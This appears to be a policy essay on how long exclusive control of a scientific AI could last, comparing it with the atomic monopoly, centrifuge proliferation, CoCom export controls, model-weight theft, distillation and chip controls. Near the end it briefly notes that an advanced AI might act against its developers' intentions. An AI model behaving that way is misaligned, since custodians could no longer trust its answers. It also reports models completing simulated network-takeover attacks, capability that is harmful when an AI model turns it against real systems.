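Michael Horowitz has a broader theory, which covers military innovations of every kind. Brow uses it in his comparison of radar, the bomb and stealth. Horowitz calls it adoption-capacity theory, and it predicts how states will respond to an innovation from two requirements:

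- financial intensity, meaning how much money and other resources a state must mobilise to adopt the innovation
- organisational capital, meaning how well a state's armed forces can change themselves to use it

An innovation that is cheap and needs little reorganisation should spread quickly. If it is expensive, fewer states will copy it, and the rest will look for another way to restore the balance of power. A state with enough money but rigid armed forces may buy the equipment and get little from it.

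The atomic bomb was extremely expensive at first. At its peak, the Manhattan Project employed about one in every thousand Americans, an effort few countries could have matched in the 1940s. But an air force that already had heavy bombers could use the bomb without changing much. Stealth was also expensive, and the Soviet Union chose to spend on air defence instead, which is the kind of response the theory predicts.

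The theory's most useful point for a custodian is that obtaining a technology is different from benefiting from it. Brow follows Horowitz in treating a major innovation as a whole system for using force, with the device as only one part, as with British radar. A state that copied a scientific AI might gain little at first if its laboratories could not test the AI's answers.

But the theory is much better at predicting which states will adopt a technology than when. It would not have predicted how quickly the poorer Soviet Union got the bomb, because that depended on Stalin's willingness to take resources from almost everything else.

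### How little help centrifuge builders needed

Scott Kemp, a former State Department adviser on nonproliferation, argues that governments expect too much from controls on nuclear equipment. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, he studied 21 programmes to build gas centrifuges and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He concluded that technology was once a serious barrier but gradually stopped being one in the 1970s and 1980s. The basic machine had hardly changed since the 1960s, while ordinary countries' industry had improved a great deal.

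Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports a finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with only minimal technical and human resources. Jenkins writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities had no outside help. The two counts probably differ because a country can get by with few resources and still receive some help.

According to the National Security Archive, a group of Brazilian chemists tried to buy centrifuges from a West German company in 1954, but the American occupation authorities refused permission. Those machines would have needed many years to enrich enough uranium for a weapon.

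Better centrifuges existed by about 1960. According to Kemp's account, which the National Security Archive cites, a team of no more than 15 people at the American company Union Carbide mastered the technology within 15 months, using the design that Gernot Zippe had brought from the Soviet Union. The company reported that even a relatively underdeveloped country could build a small plant in secret. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* adds that such a country would need foreign help to do so quickly.

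This is strong evidence that a state with competent engineers can get past supply controls. Kemp's suggestion that nearly every state could do so is less certain. Union Carbide was an experienced nuclear contractor, and several countries that developed centrifuges on their own, such as Italy and Sweden, were already industrialised. Most of these countries never made a bomb, so their success with centrifuges doesn't show how long a complete weapons programme would have taken.

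Kemp would keep the controls. They make it harder to build high-performance centrifuges or use other routes to a bomb, and they force a state to spend time solving problems that a supplier could have solved for it. He thinks they can matter most in states that are already bad at running research, such as Libya and possibly Iraq. Hymans largely agrees. If equipment is no longer scarce, the quality of the organisation has more effect on who succeeds.

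Kemp would put more effort into reducing states' reasons for wanting a bomb. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, agrees, and credits the nonproliferation treaty with much of the restraint so far. By his count, only nine states that joined the treaty are known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work afterwards, and seven of them gave it up well before they had a weapon.

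### CoCom and the quiet submarines

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, was the longest attempt to slow a superpower through export controls. The United States and its allies founded it in 1949 to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc, and it lasted until 1994. Its members, which by the 1980s included Japan and most of NATO, agreed on lists of restricted goods. Each government enforced the lists under its own laws, so a buyer could look for the most careless country or company.

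In the early 1980s the Soviet Union found two such companies. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese subsidiary of Toshiba, sold a Leningrad shipyard large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape ship propellers very precisely. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms company, supplied the controls. A smoother propeller makes a submarine quieter and so harder to track. CoCom prohibited the sale, so Toshiba Machine told the Japanese government that it was exporting a simpler model.

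CoCom learned of the deal in 1985 from Kazuo Kumagai, an employee of the trading company that had helped arrange it. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and at first accepted its denial. The affair became public in 1987, and the next year the United States banned Toshiba Machine's products for three years. By then the machines had been at the shipyard for several years.

The Toshiba sale can't have been the only reason Soviet submarines became quieter, though many American politicians blamed it. The submarines had started getting quieter in the 1970s, before the machines arrived. John Walker, an American naval communications specialist who spied for the Soviet Union from the late 1960s, had helped show the Soviet navy how easily the Americans could follow its submarines. Norwegian police also found that companies in other CoCom countries had sold similar machines earlier. The Toshiba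 machines probably helped the shipyard produce good propellers faster and more consistently.

CoCom's known failures are an incomplete measure of its effect, because they leave out the machines that stayed in the West. The Soviet Union had to use front companies and pay extra for equipment that a Western manufacturer could simply order, and smuggled equipment was hard to service. That equipment still helped the Soviet Union narrow the Western lead in microelectronics, and weaknesses in the Soviet economy also explain much of the lead that remained. CoCom most plausibly made catching up more expensive and delayed it by some years in the fields where the Soviet Union needed many machines that required regular maintenance.

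### A simple model of catching up

These barriers overlap in time. A country can look for uranium while its physicists work on a design and its officials recruit staff. Suppose that design takes $D$ years, materials take $M$ and building the organisation takes $O$. If all three start together and the country needs all of them, the catch-up time is the longest of the three:

$$T = \max(D, M, O)$$

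The numbers in this table are purely illustrative.

| Situation | Design | Materials | Organisation | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 5 years | 4 years | 3 years | 5 years |
| Stolen design | 1 year | 4 years | 3 years | 4 years |
| Stolen design, materials easier to get | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| No theft, controls on materials | 5 years | 6 years | 3 years | 6 years |
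| Stolen design, controls on materials | 1 year | 6 years | 3 years | 6 years |

The theft saves four years of design work but brings success forward by only one year, because the rival still has to wait for materials. This is one reason to distrust any estimate that treats all the years of research in a stolen document as time saved.

Controls on materials delay a rival more if it has already stolen the design. Here the controls add two years to the time needed for materials. A rival with the stolen design then takes six years instead of four, while a rival without it takes six instead of five. A custodian who expects to lose a secret therefore has more reason to control whatever scarce input a rival would need to use it.

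The model leaves out several things that could change these results, most importantly that some tasks cannot start until others have finished. If the three tasks had to follow one another, they would take 12 years in all, and the theft would save the full four. Most real programmes have some tasks that must be done in sequence and others that can run in parallel. Ord's diagram of the steps to an atomic bomb has the same limitation, because it shows which steps a country had to complete but not their order. It does allow for alternative routes, such as uranium or plutonium, and a country with two possible routes could finish by whichever was faster.

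The model also treats each duration as certain. If design and materials each had an even, independent chance of taking two years or six, each would take four years on average. But the country needs both, so it would wait an average of five years for the slower one. A stolen design that removed the risk of a long delay could therefore be worth more than its effect on the average design time suggests.

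The three tasks affect one another. A stolen design can free engineers to work on the materials, and bad managers can slow all three. Stolen information can also directly shorten the search for materials, as the early news about plutonium probably did for the Soviet programme.

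## How AI capabilities reach competitors

A competitor that copies an AI's weights has the finished product, whereas a state that stole a bomb design still had years of building to do. Other ways of acquiring the AI's capabilities leave a competitor with much more work.

| Channel | What the competitor gets | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | The finished model | Chips to run it, and its own methods and data to build a successor |
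| Distillation | Some of the abilities visible in the model's answers | Access to the model, a capable model of its own to train, and chips |
| Published methods | An idea, often with evidence that it works | Engineers, data and chips |
| Moving staff | Judgement about what to try, and memories of what failed | A team, data and chips |
| Independent development | At most, the news that something is possible | Everything else |

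### Theft

No foreign state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading closed model (one whose developer does not publish the weights), but a successful thief would have good reason to keep quiet. Weights can leak without foreign espionage. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum.

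In the best-documented theft, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described the chips, networks and software of the data centres where Google trains its AI. Meanwhile, he was dealing with one Chinese start-up and founding another, and he told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Google found out about his Chinese company only at the end of 2023. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

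The material Ding took is closer to the Oak Ridge plant designs than to a bomb design. It could save time for someone building a very large data centre who had the chips to fill it, but would be little use to anyone else.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American think tank RAND proposed five security levels for AI developers, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Level 1 should keep out amateurs, level 2 professional hackers looking for easy targets, and level 3 criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level 4 should withstand most routine operations by the leading state intelligence services, and level 5 their highest-priority operations. RAND concluded that no developer could yet reach level 5, and that reaching it would require help from national security agencies.

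Companies have set themselves lower targets. When Anthropic, a leading American AI company, released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it tightened its security to stop most non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights. The measures were not meant to stop state programmes aimed specifically at the company, which the custodian of a decisive AI should expect to face. Security may have improved since then, so these documents are a better guide to what protection requires than to how well any company is protected now.

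### Learning from another model's answers

A developer can distill a stronger model without a break-in, by asking it questions and collecting its answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described training several small models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its own large reasoning model, R1. One of the small models solved 73% of the problems from an American mathematics competition, compared with 47% when DeepSeek trained the same small model by trial and error instead.

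DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning to train on, but a competitor copying another company's model usually would not see all of its reasoning. OpenAI, for instance, hides most of its reasoning models' working from users, which makes each answer less useful for training a copy. A model trained on a stronger model's answers also misses whatever its developers didn't ask about and whatever the stronger model's safeguards blocked.

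American companies say that Chinese competitors distil their models on a large scale. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and it repeated the accusation to a congressional committee in February 2026. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

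DeepSeek denied that its R1 model learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, during peer review of a paper that Nature published in September 2025. It acknowledged that the web pages it used for training might have included some text generated by those models.

Outsiders can't check the account records behind these charges, and the accusers have a commercial interest in making their competitors look dependent on them. Even accurate counts of exchanges would not measure how much time the competitors saved. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges amount to less than a fifth of the examples it used to train its own small models, so the exchanges probably explain little of what its large models can do. The much larger totals alleged for Moonshot and MiniMax could have mattered more.

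Distillation may also transfer abilities unevenly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives this as a possible reason for the weak results of Kimi K3, a model Moonshot released in July 2026. On a test of writing code that exploits software flaws, the leading American models averaged 76% and Kimi K3 scored 32%. The public versions of the American models have safeguards against such work, so a competitor would struggle to collect good examples. But Moonshot might also have trained its model less on these tasks, or had less computing power.

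### Publications, recruits and independent work

Nearly all leading language models descend from the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Companies now publish much less about their best models, but an announcement can still help competitors. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which worked through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, but kept the details secret. Four months later DeepSeek released R1 and published its method and weights. R1 performed about as well as the full version of o1 on many tests. Within weeks, other researchers had reproduced the basic effect in small models.

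DeepSeek's work took longer than four months. It had published a reinforcement-learning method for mathematics in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview appeared. DeepSeek was already well on its way, as the United States was with its first satellite, and better secrecy about o1 would probably have delayed it only a little.

Experienced staff can help a company that already has money and chips to catch up quickly. Meta released its disappointing Llama 4 models in April 2025 and spent that summer hiring researchers from OpenAI, Google and other rivals, offering some of them very large pay packages. Its next flagship model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. It scored 155.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI calculates from the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests. That was just below the 156.1 scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had come out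 a month earlier. Meta also had enormous data centres and many good researchers of its own, so the new hires don't fully explain how it caught up.

California law largely prevents companies from stopping employees from joining a competitor. Companies can only sue over what a departing employee takes, as xAI did in August 2025, when it alleged that a former engineer had copied confidential files before leaving for OpenAI. Some Chinese companies are stricter. DeepSeek reportedly held some employees' passports in 2025, a milder restriction than the one the United States placed on the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, whom it barred from leaving the country from 1950 to 1955.

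How much a recruit or a spy helps a rival depends on what drives AI progress. If better models come mainly from larger training runs, a rival without the chips gains little from learning the leader's ideas. But one departing researcher could give away most of the lead if progress depends on a few ideas that are simple to explain. Much of the useful knowledge is probably judgement about data and which experiments to run, which is slow to write down or teach.

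### Computing hardware

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia, the leading chip designer, responded with a slower chip that complied with the rules. DeepSeek used about 2,000 of these to train the model on which it built R1. The United States banned exports of that chip too in October 2023. Smugglers have also supplied chips, and in December 2025 American prosecutors announced a case involving at least $160 million worth. That month President Trump decided to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a far better chip than the earlier export versions, with the American government taking a quarter of the revenue.

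Some researchers would extend such controls into an international system. Hatz describes the Chips for Peace proposal, under which participating states would regulate the most advanced AI at home, share its benefits and jointly withhold essential inputs from states that did not join. Unlike CoCom, it would offer outsiders something for joining.

A limited supply of chips holds back a follower less than a leader, because matching a capability takes less computing than reaching it first. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, which came out in January 2026 and scored 148.2 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-5, which had scored 150.0 less than six months earlier, took perhaps $6.6 \times 10^{25}$, or 11 times as many. The GPT-5 figure is speculative, but even a large error would leave a considerable difference.

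The hardware needed to run a given capability also shrinks quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that, on several measures, the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the best models available. Export controls can't keep a fixed capability away from a state for long if an ordinary gaming computer can soon run it.

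Chip export controls can have more effect on how many copies of an AI a rival runs. China still can't make the most advanced chips in quantity, and its prototype lithography machine has not produced a working chip.

It is hard to tell how much the controls have achieved so far, because nobody can observe how Chinese companies would have done with unlimited chips. Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones despite four years of restrictions, which makes the controls look weak. But Epoch AI also found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American.

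### How far behind the followers are

The best estimates of the lag come from Epoch AI and two government bodies, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. Open-weight models are those whose weights anyone can download.

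| Source | Followers | Leaders | Abilities tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Best open-weight models | Best closed models | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese models | Best American models | Many benchmarks combined | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Best closed models | Cyber attack only | 4–7 months |
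| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Best American models | Five fields, including science | About 8 months |

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson calculated Epoch AI's four-month figure by taking the best open-weight model available on each day and finding the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Because index scores are uncertain, they recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. They counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is generous to open models, and when they required the open model's central score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

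The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to make that improvement. The same data can therefore yield estimates that a follower is four, six or eight months behind.

AISI tested two leading Chinese open-weight models. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Beijing company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short cyber tasks as the best models from February. On long simulated attacks, it matched one from the previous November. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the main simulation, scoring below a model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even then, so it trailed the frontier by more than seven months on that test. AISI found that the gap had narrowed since 2025, when it was 6–10 months for most of the year, but warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

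Followers can come this close without being rich. CAISI reports that Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, though investors have since valued it at far more.

CAISI used a method from educational testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. It estimated an ability $\theta_i$ for each model and a difficulty $\delta_j$ for each task, so that the chance of success is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

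A model's ability can be measured as the difficulty of the tasks it has an even chance of completing. By this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about level with GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek chose, it was level with models only two months old.

Much of the disagreement about the gap between models comes from the choice of test. On a well-known set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On CAISI's private test of translating software between programming languages, they scored 44% and 78%. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and a test on which every good model scores near the maximum can't show how much those models differ.

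This also helps explain how Stanford University's 2026 AI Index could describe the United States and China as nearly level. The index put the gap between their best models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), but a few percentage points can still take months to gain.

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. According to the same analysis, private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting can lower the scores.

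American companies overtake one another much faster than Chinese ones catch up with them. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026 the leading model changed 17 times, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Seven weeks is a poor estimate of how long a state could hold a lead over a rival state, because the count includes any model that overtakes an earlier one from the same company, and because American companies have similar chips and hire one another's staff.

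### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too dangerous to release generally because it could attack computer systems. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes how the company instead gave the model to selected partners as part of an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software.

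AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* supports the view that the model was an advance. AISI tested models on a 32-step attack to take over a simulated corporate network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-protected company.

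OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that by mid-May a version of GPT-5.5 had also taken over the whole network in its best attempt. OpenAI could not have built the model in 16 days, so it must have been close already, and Anthropic could not have prevented this by guarding its weights better. Both companies are American, so the case shows how quickly a domestic competitor can catch up, but not how quickly a rival state can.

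Kimi K3, a Chinese model, finished the network about three months after Mythos Preview. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model, released on 16 July, succeeded once in ten attempts. But it averaged only 17 steps, closer to the best model of February than to Mythos Preview, and the strongest American models were by then averaging 28.5. Kimi K3 therefore lagged by about three months in first success and about five in average performance.

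Anthropic was also improving its model during those months. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by May a newer version was finishing the network in six of ten attempts and had completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, that no model had finished before.

The delay appears to have been useful because it gave defenders a few months to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for this work. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Other AI models probably found some of these flaws, and disclosing a flaw doesn't mean that every user has repaired it. Sceptics also argued that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, since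 GPT-5.5 did about as well on many cyber tests and its release caused no catastrophe.

### Why a secret system could have a different lead

All these estimates count from one public release to another. Suppose that a leader has a working system $h$ months before releasing it, and that a rival's released model matches it $L$ months after that. If the rival had its own model working $g$ months before releasing it, the leader's real advantage was

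$$L + h - g$$

If a rival releases a matching model four months after the leader, but the leader held its model back for three months and the rival held its back for one, the real lead is six months. Epoch AI warns that leading companies do not always release their most capable models, which tends to make its estimate of the lag too low. But a rival state could also be hiding a model, which would make the published lag too long.

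Secrecy would also change $L$. Today's followers can question the leader's models, train on the answers and see which abilities are worth pursuing. They couldn't do this with a system they didn't know existed, so a well-kept secret would probably give a longer lead than four to eight months. It is impossible to tell from current data how much longer, because no rival has had to catch up with a leading model without these advantages. Rivals would still do their own work, as OpenAI did while Anthropic was developing Mythos Preview.

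A lag in months also doesn't measure how much the leader can accomplish in that time. If a secret system sped up its owner's research, a rival four months behind could face a much larger gap in ability than Chinese companies face today.

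## Does the record support the claim for a scientific AI?

People who say that exclusive control cannot last may mean that rivals will eventually get the capability, that they will get it within months, or that no arrangement can delay them long enough to matter. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

### Will rivals get it eventually?

Great powers determined to match a rival's major weapon have usually done so. The Soviet Union had an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and China had stealth fighters about 34 years after the United States did. Germany and Japan failed to build an atomic bomb, but military defeat ended their programmes.

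A scientific AI should be easier to steal than a bomb, because a thief who copies its weights needs only enough chips to run it.

The best current counterexample is ASML's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, which China has not yet matched despite hiring people who worked on it. The monopoly is only seven years old, counting from the first commercial chips, so China may just need more time.

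Most states still have no nuclear weapons, but that may be less reassuring for AI because the hardware needed for a given capability shrinks so quickly. However, outsiders benefit from this largely because some companies publish their models' weights, which a custodian of an exclusive AI would not do.

A great power would therefore probably get a scientific AI eventually. Smaller states might too, if the hardware it needs keeps getting cheaper and someone publishes a comparable model.

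### Will they get it within months?

The strongest evidence for a lag of months is that, by current estimates, the best Chinese and open-weight models are already roughly four to eight months behind the leaders. Ord guesses from the history of the atomic bomb that key ideas would leak in about two months to two years, even with security as good as Los Alamos's. He concludes that developers can't leave safety research until just before they build a very powerful AI, because they would have almost no lead in which to do it.

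Ord's own dates suggest a slightly wider range. Soviet intelligence had a summary of the MAUD report two months after British scientists finished it, but took almost three years to learn of the American idea for a plutonium bomb. The first Soviet atomic spying, in 1940, targeted Germany, so a country that concentrated on the right target from the start would probably be faster. Ord also suggests that a belief in open technology could motivate people to leak secrets, much as communism did in the 1940s.

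Ord's guess is about ideas, though, and a rival that stole only an idea could still need years to use it. If the rival stole the model's weights and already had the chips to run them, the lag could be shorter than Ord's range.

There are few historical examples of a rival catching up within months. The clearest is the first American satellite, which was almost ready when the Soviet Union launched its first. Leading AI developers are currently similarly close, so rivals could plausibly match the next model that any of them announces after a short lag. A system that its custodian had kept secret from the start would probably be harder to match.

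Scarce hardware could lengthen the lag further. Hatz finds that proposals for controlling AI often treat advanced chips as the equivalent of the nuclear material in a bomb. The comparison is imperfect, since Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones despite chip restrictions. Chips might still be a serious obstacle if a system needed an enormous number of them to be useful.

The claim that rivals catch up within months is a fair description of today's market but not a general rule. For a secret system, the evidence is consistent with a lag of either six months or two years.

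### Could AI research widen the lead?

Unlike a bomb, a scientific AI could also help its custodian build a better one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI is already speeding up the company's AI development. Anthropic says that an AI able to design its successor without human help does not exist yet and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

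Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this feedback would become strong enough to sustain itself. By this they mean that progress would keep accelerating even if the developer added no more researchers or computing power. In their model, this happens if

$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Here $r$ measures how much faster AI algorithms improve as research effort grows, and is about 1. $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ measures how much a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises as algorithms improve. It is about 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. The remaining term, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index. It must exceed $1/6.5$, or about 15%.

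The best available estimate is a productivity gain of about 9% per point. Anthropic's Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Engineers at the company said that AI had made them four times as productive, and $4^{1/16}$ is about 1.09. A gain of 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high.

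However, 9% is an average over a period in which AI became steadily more useful to researchers, so the latest points may have been worth more than the earlier ones. In a note on the work, two of its authors at the AI testing organisation METR (2026) call the calculation a very loose first draft and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* is more sceptical. It argues that adding AI agents and computing power to a problem also produces more waste and repetition, and predicts that progress will look more like a straight line than an explosion.

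A lead can widen even if the feedback never becomes self-sustaining. If AI doubles the pace of the custodian's research, a rival that follows the same path four months later faces twice the gap in ability. If the feedback did become self-sustaining, the gap would keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even a small difference in ability between companies or states could then become a large difference in power.

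The strongest argument that a scientific AI might break the historical pattern is that it could speed up AI research and widen the leader's advantage, but this assumes that the rival has to do its own research. A rival that stole the newest weights would close the whole gap at once, however wide. Faster progress therefore makes security more valuable. Faster progress may also favour whoever has the most chips, because new algorithms need to be tested and may work well only in very large models.

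### Why the atomic monopoly did not settle the contest

Even a long lead is worth little if its holder cannot use it in time. The United States had the only atomic bombs in the world for four years, but for most of that time it had very few of them. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives these figures:

| Year | Bombs in the stockpile | Bombs built that year |
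|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 |
| 1950 | 299 | 264 |

Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives somewhat higher counts of 11, 32, 110 and 235 for 1946 through 1949. On either count, the stockpile was tiny until 1948.

The bombs were not ready for immediate use either. Early in 1947 the United States probably had parts for only about seven, none of them fully assembled. The air force's separate command for long-range bombers, set up in 1946, struggled to work out how to use so few bombs in a war with the Soviet Union, and its bombers were slow compared with the new jet fighters. Soviet leaders knew from Klaus Fuchs roughly how small the stockpile was, so the United States could not easily bluff.

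American factories reached large-scale production just as the monopoly ended. They built 264 bombs in 1950, compared with 179 in the previous five years combined. If the Soviet Union had taken two years longer, as it might have without spies, the United States would have had more than 400 bombs before its rival had one. It is uncertain whether that would have changed Soviet behaviour. American leaders might not have threatened to use the bombs, since having many more would not have made them willing to start another world war.

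A custodian could expand its use of an AI much faster than the United States expanded its stockpile. It could run as many copies as its chips allowed, perhaps thousands on the first day the system worked. But people would still have to test the AI's answers and build things based on them, and that work might take longer than the monopoly lasted.

### How long a lead would need to be

The following example compares a custodian's lead with the time needed to make use of it. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

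Suppose that the custodian's system starts working today and that a rival has a usable equivalent $L$ months later. The rival can develop its own system in $R$ months or steal the custodian's weights after $T$ months. Either way, it also needs enough chips, which it has after $H$ months. Its delay is therefore

$$L = \max(\min(R, T), H)$$

The rival then needs $W$ months to turn the AI's answers into a weapon. The custodian starts work on a defence immediately and needs $D$ months to deploy it. The time to spare is

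$$M = L + W - D$$

If $M$ is negative, the defence comes too late.

Suppose the rival needs 12 months to develop its own system, and any theft happens after three months. The rival either has enough chips from the start or has to wait 18 months for them. The custodian needs six months to repair vulnerable software, and the rival needs one month to prepare an attack on that software. For a physical weapon, such as a new kind of missile, the custodian needs 36 months to deploy a defence and the rival needs 24 months to build the weapon.

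| Situation | Rival's delay | Software defence | Physical defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft, chips available | 12 months | 7 months to spare | Just in time |
| Theft, chips available | 3 months | 2 months late | 9 months late |
| No theft, chips scarce | 18 months | 13 months to spare | 6 months to spare |
| Theft, chips scarce | 18 months | 13 months to spare | 6 months to spare |

Theft of the weights makes both defences late if the rival has chips, but it makes no difference if chips are scarce, because the rival can't run the weights until it has the hardware. Scarce chips delay a rival that has stolen the weights by 15 months and one that has stolen nothing by six months.

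The custodian might want to build the missile itself. If both sides need 24 months, the custodian finishes first by the length of its lead, which is 12 months without theft and three months with it when the rival has chips. In both cases, the rival gets the AI well before the custodian finishes the missile. Even then, the custodian would have only its first few missiles, much as the United States had only a few bombs in 1946.

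The example probably makes hardware controls look too effective. A rival with only a few chips could still run a few copies, and one good answer might be enough, as it would have been for the German physicists who were wrong about graphite. The example also assumes that the custodian knows which weapon to prepare for, and a long lead will not help if it never asks about the right danger.

Still, a delay of a few months can matter. It could be enough to repair software, as the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview suggested, but it would be much too short for most physical defences. The claim that no arrangement can lengthen the delay enough to matter has the least support. Perfect security would probably have extended the atomic monopoly by one or two years, and a shortage of uranium also held the Soviet Union back.

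Defenders of the claim can fairly reply that perfect security was never available, and that a superpower's spies would probably get past any security a custodian could afford. Theft is therefore likely, but the custodian could still benefit from limiting access to chips and starting on its defences early.

### Where the comparison with the bomb fails

Ord recommends the history of the bomb as a source of dangers and strategies that people might otherwise overlook, not as a forecast. Some differences between the bomb and a scientific AI are large enough to change what a custodian should do.

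The Manhattan Project belonged to a government, which could isolate its scientists and did not have to sell anything. Private companies lead AI development, and they need customers. Many recent advances also depended on models that companies had published, according to an article from the Modern War Institute at the United States Military Academy. A custodian could guard its own system perfectly and still lose its monopoly to another company in the same country. Only a government could prevent that, by restricting all the country's leading developers at once.

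It would also be hard to tell when a monopoly had begun or ended. After the first Soviet atomic test, American aircraft collected radioactive dust on paper filters, but some senior officials still did not want to believe the result. No comparable evidence would reveal that a rival had started using a secret AI. The custodian might keep planning around a lead it had already lost, and its rivals might sabotage a project that was much less advanced than they feared.

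AI capability also changes from month to month. A bomb design from 1945 was still worth stealing in 1949, but an exceptional AI model may be ordinary within a year. This helps a custodian that keeps improving its system, because a stolen copy soon falls behind. It also means that guarding one system is not enough to preserve a lead.

AI has many uses and may take a long time to spread through an economy. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist cited by the Modern War Institute, argues that general technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread, and that a state's ability to absorb them often mattered more than its ability to invent them. If a scientific AI is similar, a rival with better laboratories and factories could gain more from a late copy than the custodian gained from the original. This is less likely if the AI is valuable mainly for a single discovery, such as a way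 of finding submarines.

The custodian of an advanced AI also has to control the system itself, which might behave in ways its developers did not intend. People guarding a bomb need to worry only about other people, because a bomb has no goals. The custodian would have to use part of its lead to check whether it could trust the AI's answers, and a rival that skipped those checks could catch up faster.

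### Custody that aims at delay

A custodian can plan for its monopoly to end. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that government advisers meeting before Hiroshima thought the United States should protect its monopoly on the atomic bomb for the present, but accepted that it could not keep the secrets for long. *Security Classification of Information* records that a committee working under a directive from General Groves similarly did not believe that concealing scientific information could contribute to national security "in any long term".

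A custodian that planned for delay would first ask the AI about dangers that a rival could exploit quickly, and would immediately start on the defences that take longest to build. It would also assume that its estimate of its own lead was wrong, since American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb were wrong by years. It would therefore aim to finish its defences well before it expected the monopoly to end.

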